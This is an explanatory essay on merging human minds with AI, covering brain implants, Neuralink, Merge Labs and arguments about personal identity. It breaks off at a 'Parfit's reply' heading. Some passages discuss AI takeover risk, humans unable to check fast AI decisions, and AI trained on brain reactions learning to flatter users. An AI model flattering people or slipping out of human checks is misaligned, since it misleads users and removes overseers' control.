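# Merging human minds with machine intelligence: the risk to the species and the case for slowing AI

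## The ways human minds and machines could be joined

Merging means joining human thought to artificial intelligence so closely that the AI does part of the person's thinking. It could take many forms, from constant use of a chatbot to brain implants to copying a whole mind into software. Technologists in Silicon Valley often talk about "the Merge" as a single coming event. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that it had already begun with phones, social media and search engines, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, both favour a merge, partly so that people can keep up with AI. Critics say it could end the human species, or leave everyone alive but gradually take away what they care about.

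Much of the hope and fear about merging minds with machines concerns brain-computer interfaces, which are devices that read brain activity, change it, or do both. But these are only some of the possible forms of merging. The forms differ in how much thinking moves to the machine and how hard the step is to reverse. The table below lists them roughly from mildest to most drastic, though moving more thinking to the machine doesn't always make the step harder to reverse. Someone who lets a chatbot make most of their decisions has handed over more thinking than a paralysed man who steers a cursor with an implant, but the chatbot user can stop at any time, while the man would need surgery to remove the implant.

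| Form | Thinking that moves to the machine | Way back | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reliance on a chatbot | Anything from a little to a great deal | Stop using it, if the skills remain | Everyday life |
| Wearables that read | Almost none | Take it off | On sale for sleep tracking; poor at taking commands |
| Implants that read | Little: software infers intended movements | Surgery, and loss of the regained ability | One long-term product on sale, in China; trials elsewhere |
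| Implants that stimulate | Little or none | Switch off or remove | In medical use |
| Closed-loop devices | The choice of when and how much to stimulate | Switch off or remove | In medical use for a few diseases |
| Replacement of brain functions | The whole of the replaced function | Perhaps none | Hypothetical for memory, planning and judgment |
| Uploading | All of it | None, if the scan destroys the brain | Hypothetical for humans |
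| Minds linked to each other | Spread across several people | Unknown | Hypothetical, apart from very simple signals |

### Chatbots and headsets

Using a chatbot is one way to join a mind with a machine, although the chatbot never touches the brain. People can hand over a judgment through text alone, by typing a question and acting on the answer. Of the ways to join the two, this is also the easiest to reverse, at least at first. It is harder to say whether a person can still do the work unaided after years of relying on a chatbot, and that depends more on the person's habits than on the technology.

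Wearable sensors, by contrast, sit on the head and take over almost no thinking. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The Muse headband, an EEG device for tracking sleep at home, has more than 500,000 users and agrees with a laboratory sleep test 88 to 96% of the time. These are the companies' own figures, from an announcement by Cumulus Neuroscience (2026), a health firm that works with Muse's maker. Telling deep sleep from light sleep is much easier than telling which word someone wants to type. Bone weakens the signals, and scalp devices can't yet turn thoughts into reliable commands, according to Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη*, a Greek account of a Financial Times report.

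Cognixion (2026), a Californian company, is trying to get round the problem with more AI. Its headset combines scalp readings with eye tracking, software that takes account of context, and what the company calls an AI digital twin of each patient. A trial that opened in November will enrol 30 adults with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. For 12 weeks they can use either Cognixion's system or their usual eye-tracking tablet at home, and the main measure is how much time they choose to spend on each. The poorer the signal from the brain, the more such software has to guess what the person wants to say, which is already part of thinking.

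Ultrasound may give headsets a better view of brain activity. Firing neurons draw extra blood, so a device that tracks blood flow can show where the brain is active. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, which the company captured through an intact skull. The image doesn't show brain activity, however, and the earlier successes Aleph cites in reading that activity were achieved with the skull removed. A competitor, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October to pursue the same approach without surgery, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*.

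### Implants that read

Electrodes inside the skull get a much clearer signal but require surgery. In Neuralink's procedure, a surgeon opens a small hole in the skull, and a robot that works rather like a sewing machine inserts flexible threads into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The threads carry about 1,024 electrodes, according to R&D World. When the user tries to move a hand, the implant records the accompanying brain activity, and software translates it into cursor movement. After some minutes, users stop thinking about the hand and just move the cursor.

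According to Neuralink figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several participants have reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person conveys with a mouse, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute. That is an enormous gain for someone who can't move, but about what a mouse already provides for a healthy person. Aleph, which has a rival technology to promote, estimates that a thousand electrodes can capture at most 0.001% of the brain. That is enough to control a cursor but far too little to take in a train of thought.

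The hardware is also at an early stage. In 2024 several threads slipped out of the brain of Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, weeks after surgery. He lost control of the cursor until the company changed its decoding software, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). More than 30 people have now taken part in Neuralink's trials. In late November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the company start a pivotal trial named LINK, the kind of larger study the agency requires before considering a device for sale. People with ALS may be eligible, but the company didn't announce how many people it will enrol or how long the study will run. The implant remains experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and even a successful trial would not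 guarantee approval.

Synchron, a competitor in Brooklyn, avoids opening the skull. Its Stentrode is a mesh tube that doctors thread up through the jugular vein until it rests over the motor area of the brain. Ten volunteers received the first version and used it to send messages, browse and shop. Infobae reported that the company paused trials of the second version this autumn because of a performance problem in the lead that carries the signals. Synchron says it found no safety problem.

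China has gone further towards ordinary medical use. On 13 March 2026 its regulator approved NEO, an implant from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai company Neuracle, for people whose neck injuries have left them unable to grip. NEO decodes the intention to grasp and drives an air-powered glove. ECNS's *China leads the world in invasive BCI products* (2026) calls it the world's first commercially approved invasive interface, but also calls it "semi-invasive", because the electrodes lie between the skull and the brain's outer membrane rather than in brain tissue. Surgeons had implanted it in 36 people before approval, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*. Doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it by mid-November, according to a Chinese trade report, 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). The report also says that about 120 people in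 China have had an interface in place for over a month, counting several companies' devices.

Worldwide totals depend on what is counted. In September the Financial Times reported that fewer than 200 people had received an implanted interface, and its example was a man who had one for only a few days, during brain surgery. His came from Precision Neuroscience (2026), a New York company whose thin film of electrodes rests on the brain's surface and is removed within 30 days. Precision reports more than 110 procedures, and adding these to the Chinese and Neuralink figures would bring the total above 200, so the Financial Times presumably left out most short-term implants. By any count, the people who control computers through implants number in the hundreds.

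It is unclear how safely people could live with implanted brain-computer interfaces for decades, or give them up. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published studies and found small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients, incomplete long-term follow-up and little information from removed implants. Tu counts losing functions that a participant has come to depend on as a harm, so a person may have good reason to dread having an implant removed even when removal is possible.

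### Merge Labs and the ultrasound approach

Companies that want to sell to healthy people need a product that doesn't require brain surgery. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched publicly on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game developer Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience".

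Merge's first line of research uses ultrasound to read brain activity, its founders said in interviews for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Today's electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and pick up only the neurons around them. Ultrasound travels many centimetres through tissue and, according to co-founder Sumner Norman, still resolves details of a hundred microns, about the width of a hair. On its own, it gives only a faint picture of what a neuron is doing, so Merge wants to put engineered proteins into neurons to make their activity show up more strongly in the ultrasound signal. Researchers are also studying whether ultrasound can alter brain activity, which would let one device both read and stimulate the brain.

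Most of this doesn't exist in usable form. The proteins would probably have to be delivered by gene therapy, and no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might have to sit under the skull, on the brain's outer membrane, with an external version coming only later. Merge itself gives a timescale of "decades rather than years".

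Its plans are still the clearest example of a company aiming to actually merge human minds with machines. It intends to start with patients and eventually reach the general public, and Norman describes restoring lost functions and adding new ones as points on one continuum. OpenAI expects such interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Cognixion's headset also relies on AI to guess what the user intends, but these interfaces would read far more of the brain and use a much more capable AI.

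### Devices that stimulate

Other implants send signals into the nervous system. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses and delivers them to the hearing nerve. If that nerve no longer works, an auditory brainstem implant delivers the pulses to the brainstem instead. Both devices provide hearing but do none of the listener's thinking. China approved an auditory brainstem implant on 20 October 2026, according to *中国初の埋め込み型聴覚神経インターフェース製品が正式承認* (2026), a report in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版).

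The same device can sometimes both record from the brain and stimulate it. CorTec, a German company, placed electrodes on a stroke patient's brain to aid his recovery through stimulation, and he also used the implant to control a computer. Its chief executive told Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, that he knew of no earlier case of a single device doing both. Precision's film also has FDA clearance for both uses. If this becomes common, what an implant does to its owner will depend heavily on its software, which a company can change after the operation.

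Electrical stimulation is imprecise because it affects whatever cells lie near the electrode. Karl Deisseroth shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine for work on optogenetics, a method of switching chosen nerve cells on or off with light. He thinks light could in principle replace electricity in brain-computer interfaces, but that such interfaces "probably will take a little time to build", according to Inside BCI's *Nobel laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces will take a little* (2026).

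A closed-loop device reads brain activity and adjusts its stimulation in response, without needing the user's approval each time. Doctors already use such devices to treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. In epilepsy, the implant detects the start of a seizure and sends pulses to stop it. The patient gives up only a small decision and often doesn't notice the adjustment, but this would matter much more if the device regulated mood or motivation.

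### What remains hypothetical

Existing devices replace the brain's inputs and outputs, such as hearing, grip and cursor control. None on the market replaces the brain tissue used for memory, planning or judgment. A working replacement for that tissue would be hard to reverse, because the person's brain might no longer be able to perform those functions without it.

Uploading means copying the working structure of a brain into software that then runs as a mind. It would need a detailed enough scan of the brain, a model of how all the parts behave, and a computer to run it. Nobody has done this for a human or knows how detailed the scan would have to be. If the scan destroyed the brain, the process could not be reversed.

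Linking minds to each other is about as remote. Experimenters have sent simple signals from one person's brain to another's, but nothing like a shared thought. So far, Neuralink's participants share only software. The company took a decoding model trained on one participant, kept 99% of it fixed, and found that it decoded a second participant's brain signals better than his existing decoder did, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*.

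### Harm to a person, a society or the species

Arguments about merging often confuse three questions: whether it is bad for the person who does it, bad for society, or dangerous for the whole species. A device can harm its user or society without threatening humanity. When the threads of Arbaugh's implant slipped, only he lost anything. A brain enhancement that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars might please every buyer and still harm society by giving the rich a lasting advantage at work.

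An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential for a good future, so an existential catastrophe could happen with everyone still alive. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, as a war between great powers might. Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody can undo any longer. It is an existential catastrophe only if what it preserves is so bad that humanity loses most of its potential.

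A cochlear implant changes what its user hears but not what they want, so even if every deaf person had one, no government would be harder to remove. A device that could edit loyalty, which does not yet exist, would be different if a ruler could fit it to soldiers, officials and eventually everyone. Dictatorships have ended when troops refused to fire, insiders defected or the public turned against them, and this device would prevent all three. Its wearers might feel perfectly well and tell their doctors that they had never been more content.

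## The argument that merging would keep humans safe from AI

People who want to merge with AI for safety's sake believe that staying separate from it is the greater danger. Their case rests on four claims:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans at almost everything.
2. Beings that fall far behind a more capable rival lose control of their future.
3. Humans who merge with AI will keep up with it.
4. Merged humans will keep human values, so people today could welcome the future they make.

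If all four claims are true, even a risky implant might be worth having. Most supporters argue for one or two of them and assume the rest.

### The supporters' reasons

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people should want everyone on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, humans might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) He thought probably nobody could stop this, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow.

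According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk thinks that humans pushed gorillas and other primates into zoos and small patches of jungle after becoming much smarter than them, and that AI could do the same to people. The long-term aim of his company Neuralink is a symbiosis between humans and AI. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson noted that early in 2026 he promised to make more of its implants, partly so that humans could keep pace with superintelligent systems.

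The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more optimistic than either. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects tiny robots to link the brain's outer layer, the neocortex, to cloud computers during the 2030s, and human intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045. He sees the added computing power as an extension of the brain, much like the larger neocortex our ancestors evolved.

D. Scott Phoenix, a venture capitalist who founded the AI company Vicarious, made this argument at the TED conference in April 2026. *Silicon Valley Wants to Put a Chip in Your Brain* (McHugh, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't think we are going to be able to control a God brain," but reports that he thinks people could make it more human. In the talk, he compared merging with an event about two billion years ago, when one cell absorbed another and the absorbed cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies complex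 cells with energy. He argued that AI that stays separate will replace people, according to *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (Recall, 2026), a summary of the talk. The comparison shows that a merger can last, but it is less encouraging about human independence, because mitochondria have lost nearly all their genes and can't live outside the cell.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, is more tentative. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, written around the start of 2024, he imagines everyone directing the equivalent of a thousand expert employees. He writes that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with what AI produces, though nobody knows whether it will work. He thinks mostly of wearable devices, and says a better screen or program might be enough, since writing changed how people think without touching their brains. He worries most that people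 may be unable to opt out, and he doubts that markets alone would protect their choice.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, approaches merging through "defensive acceleration", his term for speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. According to ForkLog, he wants a future with superintelligence in which people are more than pets, and he sees brain-computer interfaces as a possible first step. These interfaces could cut the delay between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he also argues that if people take part in each step of a decision, they have less reason to hand the planning to an AI, and the AI has fewer chances to do something nobody wanted.

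For years people made this case mostly in interviews and short posts. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a forum post that collects arguments on both sides, reports finding no satisfactory statement of it elsewhere. Saturnin Pugnet (2026) has now made the case at length in *Phase Lock*, a manifesto from October. It describes two ways of aligning AI, or getting it to act as people want. "Alignment-by-control" restrains the machine from outside, while "alignment-by-integration" links human values and intentions to it directly. Pugnet expects control to work for the next few years but only integration to last, and thinks people have only a short time to set the terms.

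### Is falling behind dangerous in itself?

Critics of merging seldom dispute that AI could surpass humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both spent years warning about superintelligence, and both doubt that implants would keep humans safe from it.

It is less clear that falling behind means losing control. Unlike gorillas, who had no say in what humans would want, people can influence what AI wants through how they build it, even if they can't yet be sure of the result. A small child is far less capable than its parents but usually does well because they care about it. A gap in ability is dangerous mainly when the more capable side has different aims. That may be a reason to get the AI's aims right, which is a different task from closing the gap.

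Buterin's point about pets is a good reply to this, because a well-kept dog is safe but decides very little. A benevolent AI could look after people without any implants if they only want to survive. The case for merging is stronger if they also want to run their own affairs, since benevolence may not be enough for that.

### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk thinks a better connection to computers would let people keep up with AI. Bandwidth, the rate at which information passes through a channel, is measured in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In Fridman's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, a podcast interview from August 2024, Musk put human output at less than one bit per second averaged over a day. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words)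 in that time. An AI, he said, might communicate at terabits, or trillions of bits, per second. He said even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence, and that it would be "like talking to a tree". He thought Neuralink might reach a megabit, or a million bits, per second in five years.

The daily average understates how fast people can handle information when they try, because it includes sleep and silence and treats a word as a single bit when most words carry several. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared information rates across many activities in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. As Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, they found that people typically manage about 10 bits per second in typing, movement, perception and memory, even though these use very different parts of the body and brain.

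Zheng and Meister count only information that changes the outcome of a task. In typing, that includes which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. A very fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

People seem to do everything at about 10 bits per second or less. Neuralink's best users already come close to that rate with a cursor, and Musk's megabit per second would be about 100,000 times faster. If the limit is how quickly people decide what to do next, more electrodes won't raise it much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half jokingly, that typing through a giant Neuralink might be about as fast as making a phone call.

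Suppose a person takes 5 seconds to think through a decision and 2 seconds to type it. A perfect interface would eliminate the typing time, cutting the total from 7 seconds to 5 and making the person 1.4 times as fast. No interface can do better unless it also speeds up the thinking. A paralysed man who needs 60 seconds to enter the same decision would go from 65 seconds to 5, becoming 13 times as fast.

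Supporters can fairly answer that nobody has measured the speed of thought itself. All these estimates come from people acting through their bodies, and Jiang accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist. He doubts that it could be thousands of times faster, because the brain evolved to run a body. Brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals, yet brain rhythms have stayed much the same, perhaps because mammals' muscles work at similar speeds. This evidence is suggestive at best, since evolution had little reason to produce a mind faster than its body.

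In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that sending information into the brain faster wouldn't help people think or learn faster unless the rest of the brain improved too. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large area of the brain specialises in making sense of them. He also thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body, without risking infection or bleeding.

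Phoenix hopes that implants with a million connections might let someone learn a language in an afternoon or a new skill overnight. This looks very hard for physical skills. Jiang notes that to copy a pianist's brain activity into someone else, engineers would have to match it to that person's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. He leaves open whether an implant could deliver purely factual knowledge, so a language's vocabulary may be easier to transfer than its accent.

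### Why the human might become a passenger

The obvious way past the limit is to let the AI do some of the thinking. The 5 seconds would then shrink too, and a merged person might act as fast as any AI, but only by doing less of the thinking themselves. Erler and Müller (2025) observe in *AI as IA* that a calculator relieves people of a hard multiplication without improving their mathematical ability. They acknowledge that some philosophers would count the calculator as part of the user's mind. Even on that view, the part of the mind that works out the answer isn't the part that has human wishes.

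Suppose the AI makes a decision in a tenth of a second and the human needs 5 seconds to check it. If the human checks every decision, the pair is 50 times slower than the AI alone and will lose to any competitor that drops the checks. If the AI doesn't wait, 49 decisions in 50 go ahead unchecked. This is a serious problem for Buterin's hope of keeping people involved at every step, because his faster interface speeds up communication but not the person's thinking.

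Chess players have been through something like this. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone. The programs are now so good that a human partner who overrules one usually makes the move worse.

An implant that read more of the brain might even weaken the user's control, because people prepare words they never say and movements they cancel. Jiang argues that a brain signal becomes something the person means to communicate only when they select and confirm it, which takes time. A device could skip that step and act on the first sign of an intention. It would feel quick, but it would sometimes do things the user was about to decide against.

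Altman's examples of a merge already under way fit this argument poorly, because they all describe people losing control to software. He wrote that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. He had himself become "extremely addicted to the internet". Pugnet's title has a similar problem. In electronics, a phase-locked circuit follows a master reference signal, and if the machine thinks far faster than the human, the human may be the one who follows.

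People do control things much faster than themselves. A pilot doesn't approve each adjustment an autopilot makes, and in Ball's example, the head of a vast company sets the goals and leaves the details to the staff. This works if the staff can be trusted. But people can give goals to a trustworthy AI just by talking to it, and connecting an untrustworthy AI to the brain of the person in charge doesn't make it obey and may well make things worse. A commenter in the online discussion *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* objects that an unaligned AI shouldn't have access to anyone's brain activity, and that nobody has properly defined merging.

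The hardest problem for the safety argument is that people would need to solve much of alignment before they could safely merge. Supporters have to show that the connection itself would make the AI more trustworthy, which no one can test yet. MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes experiments on people as infeasible while the interfaces are so immature, and uses a simulation instead.

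### Would merged humans keep human values?

Many supporters of merging assume that an AI would share human aims if it were part of a human. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that merging would tie an AI's motives to ours more firmly than programming could. But Strad calls the idea speculation and wonders whether people connected to a superintelligence would fully control it.

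Musk told Fridman that the cortex, which thinks and plans, spends most of its effort trying to satisfy the limbic system, which he treats as the source of basic drives, even though the cortex is much smarter. In his view, phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two. A benign AI might extend this layer and leave humans as the "source of will".

The cortex serving the limbic system is an appealing example of something clever serving something simple, but many neuroscientists would say that this picture divides the brain far too neatly. Even if the picture were right, an AI would be different, because the cortex and the limbic system grow from the same genes and die in the same body, whereas a company trains an AI separately and connects it to a person afterwards. An AI could also keep someone's basic drives satisfied while ignoring everything else they care about,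 such as their children's future or the truth.

Humans already belong to one species and fight one another all the time, which is a reason to doubt Altman's hope for "one team." Merging might leave their conflicts unresolved while giving them much better weapons.

The survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, treats human enhancement as one of several responses a society might try, along with regulating AI or giving it up. Sotala and Yampolskiy ask whether enhanced people would remain human, and whether competition would push them to change themselves until their values changed too. So merging might not preserve people's values, even if those values were good to begin with.

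### Teaching AI human values from brain signals

Some defenders argue more modestly that interfaces would make AI safer even if few people ever merge. Developers now train chatbots partly by having people compare answers and pushing the model towards the ones they prefer. Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, wants to use brain signals as well. He founded Zander Labs, which is developing headsets to pick up users' reactions without any effort on their part. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, he calls this "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem".

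Ball gives a related reason. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't put it into words, and an AI with access to brain data might still learn some of it. Pugnet also wants to train AI on brain data, and hopes engineers could use the brain as a blueprint for an aligned AI.

Better data could help because ratings are crude. A rater may give one verdict on a long answer, while a brain signal might show which sentence first made them doubt it. But people's reactions can differ from their considered judgements. They recoil from unwelcome truths and warm to flattery, so a model that learned from their reactions might become very good at flattering them. The Existential Hope interview also covers the danger that social networks will use unconscious reactions to manipulate users, which regulation alone probably can't prevent. An AI could also learn exactly what people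 value without valuing it itself.

Even if Zander is right, most people wouldn't need to merge with AI. Researchers could pay volunteers to wear removable headsets, much as they pay raters now, and everyone else could benefit from the safer AI.

### Whether implants could arrive in time

Merging can't protect people from a superintelligence that arrives before they merge. AI developers can train and release a new model within months, while an implant company has to recruit patients, operate on them and wait years to see what goes wrong. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that participants ranked ways neurotechnology might help with alignment, partly by whether each could be ready in time.

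Musk told Fridman that Neuralink might consider augmenting healthy people once thousands of patients had used the device for years at minimal risk. Neuralink's trials are still far smaller. Tu proposes a shared method for tracking implant safety throughout use, but says it needs testing at several centres and long-term follow-up before it can shape formal guidance. Merge Labs talks of a timescale of decades. If Pugnet is right that outside control will hold for only a few years, there could be a long period when control has failed and integration isn't ready.

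AI will probably speed up neuroscience too, as supporters can reply, but an AI able to redesign the connection between brains and computers would already be very powerful, and unmerged humans would have to keep it safe while it did the work. Ball's wearable devices avoid surgery and could spread much sooner, but their signal is far weaker. A merge through chatbots, which Altman also allows for, has no timing problem, but it leaves people typing and talking at their usual speed, the limit Musk wanted an implant to overcome.

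Russell's objection would hold even if implants were already available. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he remarked that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He would rather build AI that is uncertain about what humans want, learns it from their behaviour and lets them switch it off. Susan Schneider, who directs a centre on AI and the mind at Florida Atlantic University, told McHugh that the logic of having to merge to survive seemed "very twisted".

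Supporters mostly answer that it is too late to avoid the mistake. Altman thought superhuman AI was coming unless people destroyed themselves first. Phoenix told his audience that they would resist implants for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in. Yet Altman ended his post by calling for worldwide coordination on the merge, which he said would take time. If people around the world could agree on how to merge with AI, they could presumably also agree on how fast to build it.

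## Whether a merged human survives, and whether the species does

In *Artificial You* (2019), excerpted in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that some people who merge with AI might die in the process without anyone noticing. People who want to merge usually assume that they will still exist afterwards.

Her argument has two parts. The first is that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness, the felt side of seeing, hurting or thinking. If they can't, a person who replaces the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness ends their life as a conscious being. What remains is what philosophers call a "zombie", which behaves as the person did but feels nothing. The second is that even if chips can support consciousness, after enough changes whoever wakes up from the last operation may be fully conscious but a different person.

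Today's implants hardly raise these worries, because the brain's own tissue still does the thinking. In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), Schneider and Cody Turner mention a closer case, an artificial hippocampus that a laboratory at the University of Southern California was developing for people who can't form new memories. They also imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is, and philosophers have disagreed about that for centuries.

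### What has to survive

On the psychological continuity view, you are your memories, beliefs and personality, and you survive as long as they continue in an unbroken chain. A Merge customer could become silicon and still be the same person, provided the chips preserved those traits. But a device that suddenly rewrote someone's memories or temperament might end that person's existence, even if it left every neuron alive.

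Brain-based materialists think that you are the matter in your body and brain, and that your thinking can't move to anything else. If they are right, Merge kills its customers at some point during the five years, though it is hard to say when. On the no-self view, "I" is a grammatical fiction: there are thoughts and impressions but nobody who has them, so there is nobody for Merge to kill. Someone who believes this might still buy the package, perhaps because they want the universe to contain more intelligence. People who believe in souls would need to know whether the soul stays with the chips.

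A person's identity might also depend on the story they tell about their own life, as the philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd have argued. This matters for mild forms of merging too. Turner and Schneider discuss SenseCam, a camera worn round the neck whose pictures can be edited into a record of the wearer's life. For someone with Alzheimer's disease, such a record might preserve links to the past that the brain has lost, which counts as a gain on the psychological continuity view. But if the device also determines the story, the wearer may do less of the storytelling that Schechtman and Rudd think helps make someone a person.

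Many enthusiasts for merging, including Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, hold a version of the psychological view that Schneider calls patternism. Patternism holds that your essence is the way your brain processes information, that is, how its senses, memory, attention and reasoning work and fit together. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes rushing past rocks in a stream. The molecules change every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. If a person is such a pattern, it shouldn't matter whether neurons or chips carry it.

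Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, and does not exist in space or time, whereas minds exist in time and cause things to happen. A patternist can answer that a person is a running program, which has a location and effects. The objection that someone could run the program twice is harder to answer.

### The duplicate and the jewel

In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has a brain condition that could kill him at any moment. He pays a company to copy his mind into an android body. The android will receive his property and legal identity, while the original Jake lives out his days in a comfortable colony on the Moon. Lying in the scanner, he looks forward to his new life. Then the doctor tells him he can come out, and he is still in his old body, with the same brain condition. Somewhere else, the android remembers getting into the same scanner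 and believes the treatment worked.

By patternist standards, the man and the android are both Jake because they have the same mental configuration. But if both are Jake, then the man is the android, which can't be right when only one of them is dying. Having the same pattern is therefore not enough to make someone the same person. Schneider calls this the reduplication problem.

She considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who leaves the laboratory and flies to the Moon follows such a path, while the android appears somewhere else. This gives a sensible answer about Jake, but it also means that a scan can't save anyone's life, and few customers would pay for a replacement who outlives them. Replacing a brain bit by bit inside a living head might still meet the requirement, since the person never jumps from one place to another.

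In Greg Egan's short story *Learning to Be Me* (1990), almost everyone has a small computer called the jewel in their head. It receives the same sensory signals as the brain and learns to produce the same responses. A device called the teacher corrects the jewel whenever their responses differ. As adults, people have surgeons give the jewel control of the body and remove the brain, which would otherwise age and die. Those who have switched say they feel exactly as before.

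The narrator keeps putting off the switch from brain to jewel. One day he finds his body moving and speaking without him. He works out that the teacher has failed and that he is the jewel. The brain had controlled the body all along, and he had only seemed to control it because the teacher kept him in sync with the brain. The satisfied customers in the story are weak evidence that people survive the switch, because the jewel was trained to say what the brain would have said. Egan makes the jewel conscious, so the story raises doubts about whether the original person survives but doesn't address the worry that the replacement would be a zombie.

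### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks chips can probably support consciousness. He first argued for this in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995); "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience. In *Mind Uploading* (2014) he applies the argument to a tiny machine that attaches itself to a neuron, learns how the neuron behaves and replaces it. The machine then moves on to the next neuron, until none are left. Each replacement responds exactly as the original did, so the person's behaviour never changes.

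Chalmers considers three things that could happen to consciousness as chips gradually replace a brain's neurons. It could vanish all at once, but then a single neuron, or part of one, would make the difference between a full inner life and none. It could fade, but then someone halfway through might see only in black and white while praising the colours of a sunset and sincerely believing they saw them. That person would be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. That leaves the third possibility, that consciousness lasts to the end, in which case a mind made entirely of chips would be conscious too.

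This is probably the best argument that chips could be conscious, but Mogensen resists it in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, partly by assuming that consciousness is vague in the way baldness is. A man can go bald even though no single hair makes the difference. Also, the chips copy every output of the neurons, including those that drive speech, so the half-replaced person would report that nothing had changed whether or not it was true. Chalmers relies less on this report than on how strange it would be for anyone to be so wrong about their own experience. Still, someone who doubts that chips can feel may also doubt that they can hold sincere beliefs about feeling.

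Schneider has proposed a "chip test" to settle the matter. Doctors would replace tissue in a region involved in consciousness with a chip and ask patients whether anything was missing. This would catch a bad chip, since a patient who lost the experience of sound would presumably complain. But a chip that perfectly copied the tissue's function would pass whatever the patient felt, because the patient would give the same answers as before. The test would therefore be least reliable for the most accurate chips, which people would most want to buy.

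Even if chips can be conscious, they may not preserve the person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. He also imagines a scan that creates a digital Dave and leaves the biological Dave unharmed. Most people would say the biological one is the real Dave, and it is unclear why the digital one would become Dave if the scan had destroyed the brain. Some philosophers reply that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so the digital Dave is Dave only when the biological one is gone. A drawback of this reply is that your survival can depend on what happens to somebody else's body. Chalmers leans towards thinking he would survive, but says he would hesitate before destroying his brain to find out.

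### Parfit's reply

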